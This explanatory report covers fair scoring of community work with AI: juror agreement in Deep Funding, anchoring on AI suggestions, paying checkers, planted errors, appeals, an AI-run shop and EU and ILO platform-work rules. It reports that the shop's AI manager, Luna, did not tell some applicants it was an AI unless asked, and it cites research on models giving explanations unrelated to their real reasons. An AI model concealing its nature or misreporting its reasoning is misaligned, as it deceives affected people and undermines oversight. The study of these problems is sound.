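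Traders don't know which projects the jury will examine, so they have a reason to get all the prices right. Yeung and colleagues also suggest hiding who the jurors are during trading. If traders knew that a juror favoured programming tools, they would bet on that bias as well as on the projects' merits. Hiding names can't remove a bias that most jurors share, such as a liking for famous projects, because traders can predict it without knowing who the jurors are.

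The trial included a market alongside the contest. Traders bet more than $10,000 on their forecasts. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. Running the market took about $44,000, of which about $38,000 came back. The operators regard the difference of about $6,000 as the cost of information, assuming that trading moved the market's weights closer to the jurors' views. A community considering a market would want to test that assumption before paying for one.

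The next round has $350,000 for 98 repositories. The trial's winning model picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the operators removed 27 of these for reasons such as a lack of recent activity. They then added 44 repositories from the trial, plus the repository that runs the round. The model's weights set the opening prices for these projects, and trading decides the final prices.

The operators illustrate the payout with go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum. If its weight were 10%, it would receive $35,000. With an originality of 80%, it would keep $28,000, and the other $7,000 would go to the software it relies on. Its actual weight at the time of the update was 3.1%.

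By then about 50 evaluators had made roughly 500 judgements, but trades totalled only $1,500. One trader can move prices cheaply in a market that small, and a project in go-ethereum's position would keep an extra $7,000 if it pushed its originality to 100%. The operators expect other traders to profit by correcting such a price, but this only works if enough of them are watching. According to Gitcoin's page for the round, an evaluator's judgement can override the market if the operators suspect manipulation or prices swing widely.

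A committee of three decides which of the jurors' judgements count, and keeps those with strong written reasons. Two members come from the Dev Tools Guild, a group with projects in the round, and the third is one of the round's operators. The committee's choices can change the result, so its membership leaves room for favouritism, though it doesn't show that the choices are unfair. The operators call the committee a stopgap and have asked for suggestions.

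### How far the jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons for Deep Funding. Some comparisons were between projects that Ethereum relies on directly, which are hard to rank because most of them are important. Others were between software further down the dependency chain, which ranges from essential libraries to minor scripts.

| | Similar projects | Diverse projects |
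|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Pairs that exactly two jurors judged | 60 | 28 |
| How often those two jurors agreed | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. With 60 pairs, the true agreement rate for similar projects could plausibly be from about 50% to 75%. Thinking for longer didn't seem to increase agreement, as far as one can tell from the time between a juror's votes.

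We can estimate a single juror's reliability with a simple model, which assumes that one project in each pair is more valuable and that each juror independently picks it three times out of four. Two jurors then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. In the same model, the 89% agreement rate corresponds to a juror who is right about 94% of the time. A single juror may therefore be wrong on a quarter of close calls, so an operator who overrules the AI whenever one juror disagrees will often replace a good score with a bad one. Some of the disagreement may also come from different values, in which case neither choice is objectively right.

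Jurors also had to state how many times more valuable the better project was. Their median answer was 5, but the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median of only 1.8. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, concludes from this that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about three.

Disagreement alone could explain much of that gap. If three jurors say that project A is worth five times as much as B, and a fourth says the reverse, the geometric mean of their answers, in which "five times" and "a fifth" cancel out, is about 2.2. The combined figure can therefore be far below 5 even if no juror exaggerates more than the others.

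Extreme answers can still badly distort how funding is divided. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other data, this rating gave Solidity roughly a quarter of all the funding, but the app could not show the juror this effect. The operators have considered asking only which project is better, but they kept asking how many times better because money would otherwise spread too evenly and people could gain by splitting one project into several.

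Niemerg's app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin helped publicise it. In about three months it had around 50 logins, and roughly 20 jurors completed the whole process. Most of the data came from people whom an organiser had approached personally. Nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions where an organiser sat with a project's maintainer or talked them through the app on a call. Jurors found the new app easier to use, but ease of use didn't give busy experts a reason to spend an evening on it.

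Niemerg now recommends funding a project only if someone connected with it has served as a juror. This would probably bring in more jurors, and well-informed ones. But all of them would have a stake in the result, and some would rush through the questions to qualify for the grant.

### Showing jurors the AI's answer

Verdict displays an AI's choice, its multiplier and a short explanation beside each comparison. Niemerg intended this as a reference point that jurors could argue with. But the operators use the jurors' answers to test AI-generated weights, and that test is less informative if jurors see the AI's answer before giving their own.

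The AI influences jurors through its project summaries as well as its suggestions. Niemerg based the suggestions on an existing set of weights and instructed the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. Niemerg also gave the model each project's rank from those weights so that the wording of its summary would match the project's importance. Jurors praised the summaries more than anything else in the app, and even a juror who ignores the suggestion has read a summary based on the ranking.

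The overlap is greatest for dependencies. Niemerg's AI weights set the market's opening prices and fill in the form that maintainers correct. The corrected forms then help to settle the market. Maintainers made meaningful changes, typically to four to seven entries, but someone who changes five entries out of 70 has approved the other 65, perhaps without looking at them.

Experiments in medicine show how strongly an AI's suggestions can influence human judgement. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people read medical scans with an AI's suggestion in view. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites another study in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

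When checkers go along with an AI's mistakes, the operator overestimates its accuracy. If the AI gets 20 scores in 100 wrong and the checkers accept half of those mistakes, they find only ten, and the operator concludes that the AI is 90% accurate when it is 80% accurate.

The simplest remedy is to record the juror's answer before revealing the AI's. The juror can then change it, and the operator keeps both versions. To measure how much the AI's answers influence jurors, the operator can hide them on a random half of the comparisons. If jurors agree with the AI 65% of the time when its answer is hidden and 85% when it is shown, then showing it raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and only the 65% is evidence about the AI's quality.

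Paying people to think for themselves is a less reliable remedy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the point that copying an AI can be perfectly rational. In their model, a person earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort of λ if they work the answer out. They accept the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

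If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer loses nothing, and the effort of answering independently is equivalent to losing 1.5 pence, the last term is 0.25. People will then copy the AI unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than 25 percentage points.

The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw an AI's answer and could accept it or work out the answer themselves. One group could earn a bonus for working out any photograph correctly, and another group could earn it only on photographs where the AI was unsure.

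| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but many clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some will have reached that answer themselves, while others admitted doing this to collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally far too small to detect with 60 people per group. An operator who wants independent judgements would do better to hide the AI's answer than to pay people to ignore it.

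### Why checking gets harder to reward as the AI improves

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so a checker has less reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

A short calculation shows why. Checking one score costs the checker c in time and attention. The AI is wrong with probability e, and careful checking raises the chance of catching an error by d. Each check therefore leads to one more caught error with probability e × d. If the checker earns a bonus only for catching errors, checking is worthwhile when the bonus is at least:

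c / (e × d)

If checking costs 50 cents and d is 0.8, the bonus has to be ten times as large when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus | Chance of earning any bonus in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 | 81% |
| 1% | $62.50 | 15% |

The operator pays an average of 50 cents per check in both cases, because the larger bonus is paid a tenth as often. But the checker is much worse off, since someone who checks 20 scores at the lower error rate will most likely get nothing. A $62.50 bonus also gives checkers a reason to dispute correct scores, or to arrange a mistake with a contributor and split the money.

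The operator's costs rise too if it pays for accuracy, with a fixed sum for each score that is right after checking. If the AI is right 99% of the time, so is a checker who approves everything without looking. The payment still has to be $62.50 to make checking worth the checker's effort, but the operator now owes it on almost every score. Checking 100 scores would cost about $6,240 for $50 worth of effort.

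*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of keeping checkers attentive grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. Other rules based on accuracy, such as a prize for getting 95% right, may slow the growth but can't stop it. Testing the checker on a random sample of ordinary cases doesn't help, because the AI is right on nearly all of those too. The proof assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate, so an operator who rewrites the rule each time the AI improves might do better than the theorem suggests.

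Checkers may also become worse at their job. *The Institutional Window* models people who keep their skill partly by dealing with the AI's failures, so they need to do more cases unaided as failures become rarer. For radiologists, it puts the share of cases they need to do unaided at more than nine in ten. In the bonus calculation, a checker whose d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 needs twice the bonus. Overconfidence in the AI can add to the problem. Qi and Wang model people who divide limited time among projects they do with an AI. If these people overrate the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI then makes the combined results worse.

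Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or stop checking and accept occasional failures. The food network could sensibly accept failures when only a packet of coffee is at stake, but doing so would be reckless when the AI decides whether a fridge is cold enough for chicken.

The Wharton summary also recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. Suppose the allocator is wrong on 1% of scores overall, but three-quarters of its errors fall among the 5% of scores that rest on very short shift notes. The error rate among those scores is 15%, so the smallest bonus for checking them is $4.17 instead of $62.50. The committee should still check a few other scores at random, or it won't notice when the AI develops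 a new weakness.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding errors on purpose. The operator replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of cases, and pays a bonus whenever the checker gets one of those cases right. If s is the share of planted cases, the smallest bonus in the example becomes:

c / (s × d)

The AI's own error rate has dropped out of the formula. With one case in ten planted, the bonus is $6.25 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. Here are the three ways of paying for 100 checks when the AI is wrong 1% of the time:

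| What earns a bonus | Size of bonus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each score that is right after checking | $62.50 | About $6,240 |
| Each AI error caught | $62.50 | $50 |
| Each planted error caught, with ten planted | $6.25 | $50, plus the cost of planting |

Planting false cases costs about the same as paying for real errors, but the checker earns smaller bonuses much more often. The operator also knows the right answer in advance, so there is nothing to argue about. But somebody has to prepare the false cases. At $2 of work each, ten of them add $20. They also take up a tenth of the checker's time and reveal nothing about the real scores. An operator who plants more can therefore offer a smaller bonus but learns less from each hour of checking.

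The method depends on checkers being unable to recognise a planted error without checking the answer. If they can partly guess which answers are planted, they have less reason to check the others, and if they can always tell, they have no reason to. An operator can plant errors by altering some of the AI's answers, which is easy but may produce mistakes that look unnatural. It can also reuse real errors that the AI made in the past and people corrected. These look natural, but a new scheme won't have many of them.

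Yin and colleagues also assume that checkers know the rules and respond to them rationally, and that the operator knows roughly how much effort checking takes. Their experiments used real survey and protein data, but the checkers were simulated and behaved as the theory says they should. Compared with other methods, planting false cases reduced the budget needed for equally precise results by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. It still did better when the simulated checkers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort. Real people might behave differently if they resented the false cases.

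Testing volunteer checkers with planted scores could make their work worse. This is a serious concern because motivated workers in Herz and Zihlmann's study did worse once someone started checking them. The committee should tell checkers that some cases are tests, remove names from old errors before reusing them, and ensure that no planted score affects anybody's points.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the checkers miss. If checkers catch eight of ten planted errors and find four errors among 90 real scores, the true number is probably closer to 4 / 0.8 = 5. Yin and colleagues include a similar correction in their estimates. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

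### How many scores to check

Random checks find frequent errors quickly. If the AI misjudges one volunteer in ten, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error, but if it misjudges one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%. After n checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is about 10% after 30 checks and 1% after 300.

These figures assume the checker is always right. A juror who is right on three out of four close calls will disagree with a perfect AI on 25% of them, and with a 90% accurate AI on 30%. The committee would need more than 300 comparisons to tell these two AIs apart with reasonable confidence, which would take at least 14 hours at the 2.8 minutes per comparison that Deep Funding's jurors typically took. It would also have to have two people judge some of the same comparisons to find out how reliable its jurors are.

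A majority vote among five such jurors would be right about 90% of the time. The committee would then need fewer comparisons, but five judgements for each, so it would save little or no work. To learn how good the AI is overall, the committee should assign just one juror to most comparisons. Panels are better for individual scores that matter a lot, such as those a volunteer has disputed.

The food network could randomly check about ten of its 60 scores each week. Reaching 300 checks would take more than half a year, so the committee will never know the error rate precisely. But if the AI started to misjudge one volunteer in ten, careful checkers would have a 65% chance of noticing within a week and a 96% chance within three weeks. Random checks protect small groups less well. If six volunteers write very short notes, ten checks a week will reach only one of them on average, so the committee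 should check all six volunteers' scores for a month.

Deep Funding's experience suggests that people are unlikely to do this alone at home. Two committee members could stay for half an hour after the Saturday sorting, judge the same records separately, and look at the AI's scores only after writing down their own. They probably don't need a bonus, because they already care about the network and can see each other working. If the committee has to bring in outsiders, it could pay them a fixed fee per session and invite back those who catch the planted errors.

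## Giving people notice, appeal and a say in the rules

Random checks will catch some of the AI's unfair scores, but a volunteer who gets one shouldn't have to wait for the committee to select it by chance. Volunteers may also want to know in advance what counts toward their scores, to give their side and to help decide the rules. Researchers call this procedural fairness, which means fairness in how people reach a decision, whatever they decide.

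### Fair procedures at work

Researchers usually count a procedure as fair when it is consistent, uses accurate information, and lets people be heard and appeal. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, pooled 183 studies and compared how strongly fair procedures and fair outcomes correlate with people's attitudes and work.

| Correlation with | Fair procedures | Fair outcomes |
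|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Performance | 0.36 | 0.15 |

People's satisfaction with a decision correlates more strongly with what they got than with how the organisation decided, but the opposite is true of their performance. These correlations probably overstate the effect of procedures, because people who like their job tend to think well of their employer's procedures, and good workers may get better treatment.

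Jerald Greenberg's experiment in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) gives better evidence of cause and effect. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons thoroughly and with obvious regret, while managers at the other said little. Theft rose at both plants, but less where managers had explained the cut. Because each approach was tried at only one plant, some other difference between the plants could have contributed.

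A hearing also makes people feel more fairly treated, even if it comes too late to affect the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had 179 students work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards thought it was fairer than those who had no say did. An operator could therefore make volunteers feel more fairly treated by adding a comment box that nobody acts on. Their answers to a survey about fairness would improve even though their scores were still wrong.

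In all these studies, people made the decisions. Explaining an AI's criteria in advance may do less to increase effort, since the food-bank volunteers in Abel and colleagues' experiment did not write for longer after learning what the AI was told to look for.

### Explaining a score and changing it

Explaining a low score to a volunteer helps correct it only if someone has the authority to change it on appeal. In the invented season when the AI gave 20 unfair scores, four of the people affected complained. If the committee corrects three of those four scores, 17 unfair ones remain. Showing everyone the records behind their score might lead ten people to complain, and at the same success rate the committee would correct seven or eight scores.

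An explanation is useful for an appeal only if it includes something the person can dispute. If a volunteer is told "You lost two points because the log has no check-in for Tuesday" rather than "Your score reflects your overall engagement", they can reply that their phone was dead and that the baker saw them.

The stated reason also has to be the real one. Language models can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves more accurately, and an operator can test this easily. If the AI gives the missing check-in as its reason, the committee can add the check-in to the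 record and have the AI score the week again. If the score stays the same, the explanation was wrong.

A survey of platform workers in Texas suggests how much an appeal can matter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That means roughly one worker in seven lost access to work despite having done nothing wrong. The figures are self-reported, and workers who had trouble with a platform may have been more likely to respond.

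Appeals can't replace random checks. Hardly anyone appeals a score that is too high, so appeals correct only scores that are too low, and mostly for people confident enough to argue. When rewards come from a fixed pot, every successful appeal also takes a little from members who stayed silent.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents fail, has tested several of these questions on real staff at a shop in San Francisco. It leased the premises for three years and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the hours and hired the workers, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

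Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Leaving it out plausibly attracts more applicants, but people who would turn the job down if they knew who the manager was have an interest in knowing, which is a reason to tell them.

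Luna also wrote an attendance policy but later forgot it because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker in August 2026. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised telling the worker in a conversation, which in practice meant a human would deliver the news.

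The legal arrangements limited what Luna could do. Andon Labs employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. When it launched the shop, the company said "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but it added "For now", according to Fortune (2026).

The case shows that an AI manager can write a clear rule and still fail to apply it. A worker who has been late a dozen times and still has the job can reasonably conclude that the rule is no longer in force. Patchy enforcement can also be less even-handed than none. Suppose two volunteers each miss a shift in different weeks, and the agent remembers to apply the penalty with probability m. The chance that exactly one of them gets it is:

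2 × m × (1 − m)

If the agent always remembers or always forgets, it treats the two volunteers, who did the same thing, the same way. If it remembers half the time, it treats them differently half the time.

A better model might not lose the handbook, but an operator can avoid relying on the AI's memory by having an ordinary program count missed shifts every week and send the list to a committee member. If a rule has lapsed, the committee should announce that it is back before anyone loses points under it.

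The review at Andon Market also had a weakness, because the people who reviewed the dismissal belonged to the company that had prompted Luna to consider it. They may well have been right. A colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires described the former co-worker as unreliable and was not troubled by the dismissal. But a reviewer who has started a case is poorly placed to judge it. In the food network, a committee member who asks the agent to check someone's record should let another member make the decision.

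One dismissal can't show whether AI managers are stricter or more lenient than people. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner, but there was no human-run shop to compare with. The case also can't show whether Luna treated the staff alike, because that would take everyone's attendance records. The lab also watches for failures that an ordinary employer might never notice. The colleague called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor, which suggests that the AI's absence affected the workers' experience as much as its judgement did.

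Applying a rule consistently is not enough either. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the system was at fault because it ignored why riders had missed work. A hearing before the penalty would have revealed their reasons.

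### What the European directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes much of this a legal duty for companies that organise paid work through apps and websites. Its rules on algorithms apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

Some rules limit the data a platform's automated systems may use. The systems may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while someone is off duty, or try to predict whether a person will join a union. An allocator that read private messages between couriers to find out who was training newcomers would break these rules, even if the purpose was good.

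The notice must be in writing and in plain language. It covers what the systems monitor, which decisions they make or support, the main factors in those decisions and how much each factor counts. Workers must get it by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Applicants must get it before the selection procedure starts, so a platform that hired people as Luna did would have had to tell them about the system. An operator bound by these rules would find it hard to keep its scoring formula secret to prevent gaming.

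For individual decisions, the duties grow with what is at stake:

- Workers can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority for the job.
- If the platform restricts or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
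- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract.
- A worker can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

Under the text, the two weeks for a correction start at the decision, while the two weeks for a reply start at the request. A worker who waits ten days before making the request could therefore get the reply after the correction deadline. The article on explanations and reviews also excludes people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

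At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. The staff who do this must have the authority to overrule the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Before a platform introduces such a system or changes it substantially, it must inform and consult employees' representatives, though they cannot veto the decision. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for an expert to help the representatives, if the expense is reasonable.

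Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had put parts of the directive into effect. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

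The delay matters because a courier usually can't rely on a directive in a dispute with a private company until their country passes a law that does what the directive requires. But older laws still apply. In August 2026, more than three months before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The international convention

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Convention No. 193 is the first global treaty on the subject. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Bot Populi lists Australia,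 Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom among the 14 that abstained. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and they must then put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*).

Its rules on algorithms cover much the same ground as the directive but ask for less.

| | EU directive | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What the system monitors and decides, the main factors and how much each counts | That the system is in use, and how far it affects working conditions or access to work |
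| Explanation | Any decision the system takes or supports | Significant decisions that harm working arrangements and access to work |
| Review | Written reply within two weeks | "As appropriate", for withheld pay, suspension, deactivation or dismissal |
| Human role | A person must decide to suspend or dismiss | "Appropriate human involvement" |

The last phrase is open to interpretation. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, reads it as requiring a person who can look at the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision, because running the same data through the same automated logic again would not be a real review. That reading seems sensible, but employers may argue for a weaker one. Courts will have little record of what the negotiators meant, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled this article behind closed doors.

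### Who falls outside these rules

Both texts cover only paid work, so neither covers the unpaid volunteers in the food network. The European Union's text also requires a contract between the person and the platform or an intermediary, and a service that somebody has requested.

Neither text sets a minimum for what counts as payment, so it is less clear how they apply to a scheme that lets people exchange points for goods. A packet of coffee for a season of deliveries looks more like a thank-you than a wage. If the committee pays the going rate for scrubbing fridges, the cleaners may well count as paid workers under ordinary employment law. They probably still wouldn't be platform workers, because the network exists to deliver food and paid labour isn't an essential part of what it offers.

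Other communities are borderline cases. The paid linguists at Amara On Demand could count if they work in the EU and software monitors or assigns their tasks. An open-source maintainer who receives a share of Deep Funding probably doesn't count, because nobody ordered the work and the payment depends on a judgement of its past value.

Rules for platforms also leave out many employees. Andon Market is an ordinary shop with ordinary employees, so the rules would not cover them even if the shop were in Milan. A courier may therefore have a right to human review that a warehouse worker managed by similar software lacks. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, in which 90% of the American managers and an average of 79% of the European ones worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool.

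The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people whose data an organisation holds, whether or not it pays them. A food network in the EU that logs check-ins would therefore have to let volunteers see their records and correct mistakes. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a packet of coffee does not count, but exclusion from a community that somebody depends on might.

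A volunteer committee can copy the useful parts of the directive without its paperwork. It can explain to members on one page what the agent logs, what earns points and which decisions the agent makes. It can give members the records behind each score and the name of a person who can change it. If the agent misjudges six of the 60 volunteers each week and three of those six object, the reviewer would need half an hour to look at their cases, at ten minutes each. A human should always make the decision to remove a volunteer from the rota, after hearing from that volunteer.

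### Members as rule-makers

These rights help people deal with a rule that someone else has chosen, but members can also help choose the rule. The best-known attempt is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), in which the researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to decide which recipient should get each donation.

Each participant built a model of their own views. They repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation, and a program learned how they weighed these features. They could also write their own scoring rule and then pick whichever version represented them better. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings.

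Suppose the food network used this method to decide who should get the popular Saturday bakery round. Five members' models each rank three candidates. A first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none.

| | Three models | Two models | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing regular | First | Third | 6 |
| Occasional volunteer | Second | First | 7 |
| Newcomer | Third | Second | 2 |

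The occasional volunteer gets the round, although three of the five models ranked the regular volunteer first. The Borda count favours candidates whom nearly everyone finds acceptable over those who divide opinion. A community that prefers simple majorities would want a different voting rule, so members should agree on the rule before they build the models.

When tested on past donations, the combined model spread food more evenly than the staff's decisions had, without making deliveries less efficient. Taking part also improved participants' view of the procedure and made some more aware of how hard the choices were. But the comparison of outcomes used historical records, and people who build a model over several sessions are likely to be more committed than most. In Shi and colleagues' study a year later, the human dispatcher did the matching at the same organisation, so a model that members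 help design won't necessarily end up making the decisions.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let members vote on the result instead. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four played an online investment game. Each player started with coins, often in unequal amounts, and could keep them or put them into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. An AI learned from simulated players to design a rule that would win their votes, and real players then compared that rule with rules people had designed.

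The choice of rule matters a lot when people start with different amounts. Suppose one player has ten coins and puts in five, while another has two and puts in both. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2.

| How the rule divides the fund | Player with ten coins | Player with two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| By the amount put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the share of their coins put in | 3.7 | 7.5 |

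The AI's rule was closest to the last row, but it gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of what they had. It won a majority against the alternatives. In the food network, it would give a parent who spends their only two free hours on a delivery more credit than a retired person who spends three of their 20. Many people would find that fair, but the game recorded exactly what everyone started with. A committee would have to ask volunteers how much free time they have, and those who said "very little" would get more points.

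A rule designed to win votes can also disadvantage the minority. If 50 of the 60 volunteers have cars, they could vote to award points by distance and leave the ten cyclists with almost nothing. The committee can guard against this by setting some rules that no vote can change, such as giving everyone an equal chance of getting the pleasant rounds.

Later work by the same group suggests that people also value understanding the rule. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to distribute a resource that could run out if people did not give enough back. Its policy sustained the resource better than the standard rules did. The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, which players preferred. The participants in both studies were strangers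 playing short games for money, so the finding needs testing in a lasting community. Still, it suggests a practical division of labour in which the AI searches for promising rules and people turn the best one into a short rule that members can understand.

In the 2022 study, players tried the competing rules before voting on them. The food network could do the same by running rotation for one month and assignment by preference for another before members decide. Regulars will dominate the vote if it is held only at a weekday evening meeting, so the committee should also collect votes at the Saturday sorting and by phone. The households should have a say on delivery times and the kind of food they receive, as the recipient organisations did in Pittsburgh, because a rule that suits every volunteer could still lead to deliveries when nobody is at home.

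## Testing the scheme and watching for harm

Volunteers who try a rule for a month find out whether they like it, but they are less likely to notice if it makes everyone help a little less with tasks nobody records. The committee needs a longer trial and a comparison group to detect that decline.

Suppose the food-sharing network wants to test the shared reward for keeping newcomers. Its 60 volunteers form 20 teams of three, and a team earns points when a newcomer it trained is still working shifts after a month.

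### The order of a trial

For about eight weeks before launch, the committee should start by recording the work it doesn't plan to reward. Each Saturday, every volunteer could write on a slip of paper the hours they spent on help nobody asked for, such as covering for a friend or mending a trolley. The committee should keep the slips away from the AI so nobody has a reason to inflate the hours.

Operators often skip testing. The British health service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets in 2004, and Scotland abolished the payments in 2016. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) report in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* that nobody planned a robust evaluation of either change. According to a review of the scheme, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, weaker studies of such payments typically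 find larger benefits because they don't properly account for earlier trends.

For the next eight weeks, the AI scores people's work, but nothing depends on the scores. The committee can use this time to compare the scores with its own spot checks. It can also separate the effect of scoring from the effect of points. If people offer less unrequested help during these weeks, the scoring may be the cause, and the points can be ruled out.

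The committee then draws lots to choose ten teams that start earning points while the other ten wait. It should assign whole teams, because three people who share a van can hardly work under different rules. In *When Bonuses Backfire*, Sliwka, Vogelsang and Alfitian (2021) also assigned whole groups by lot, in this case supermarkets in a German chain that wanted to reduce absence among its apprentices. They divided 232 stores, with 346 apprentices, into three groups for a year. Apprentices in one group could earn up to €240 for months without unplanned absence, those in another could earn up to four extra days of holiday, and those in the third got no bonus.

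Absence in the group without a bonus rose by about 22% from the months before the trial to the trial year, and it rose about as much among full-time staff who weren't in the trial. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the holiday bonus appear to increase absence. Compared with the group that got no bonus, the holiday bonus had no detectable effect, but the money bonus increased absence. The journal version of *When Bonuses Backfire* reports that increase as about 50%, or more than five days per apprentice a year.

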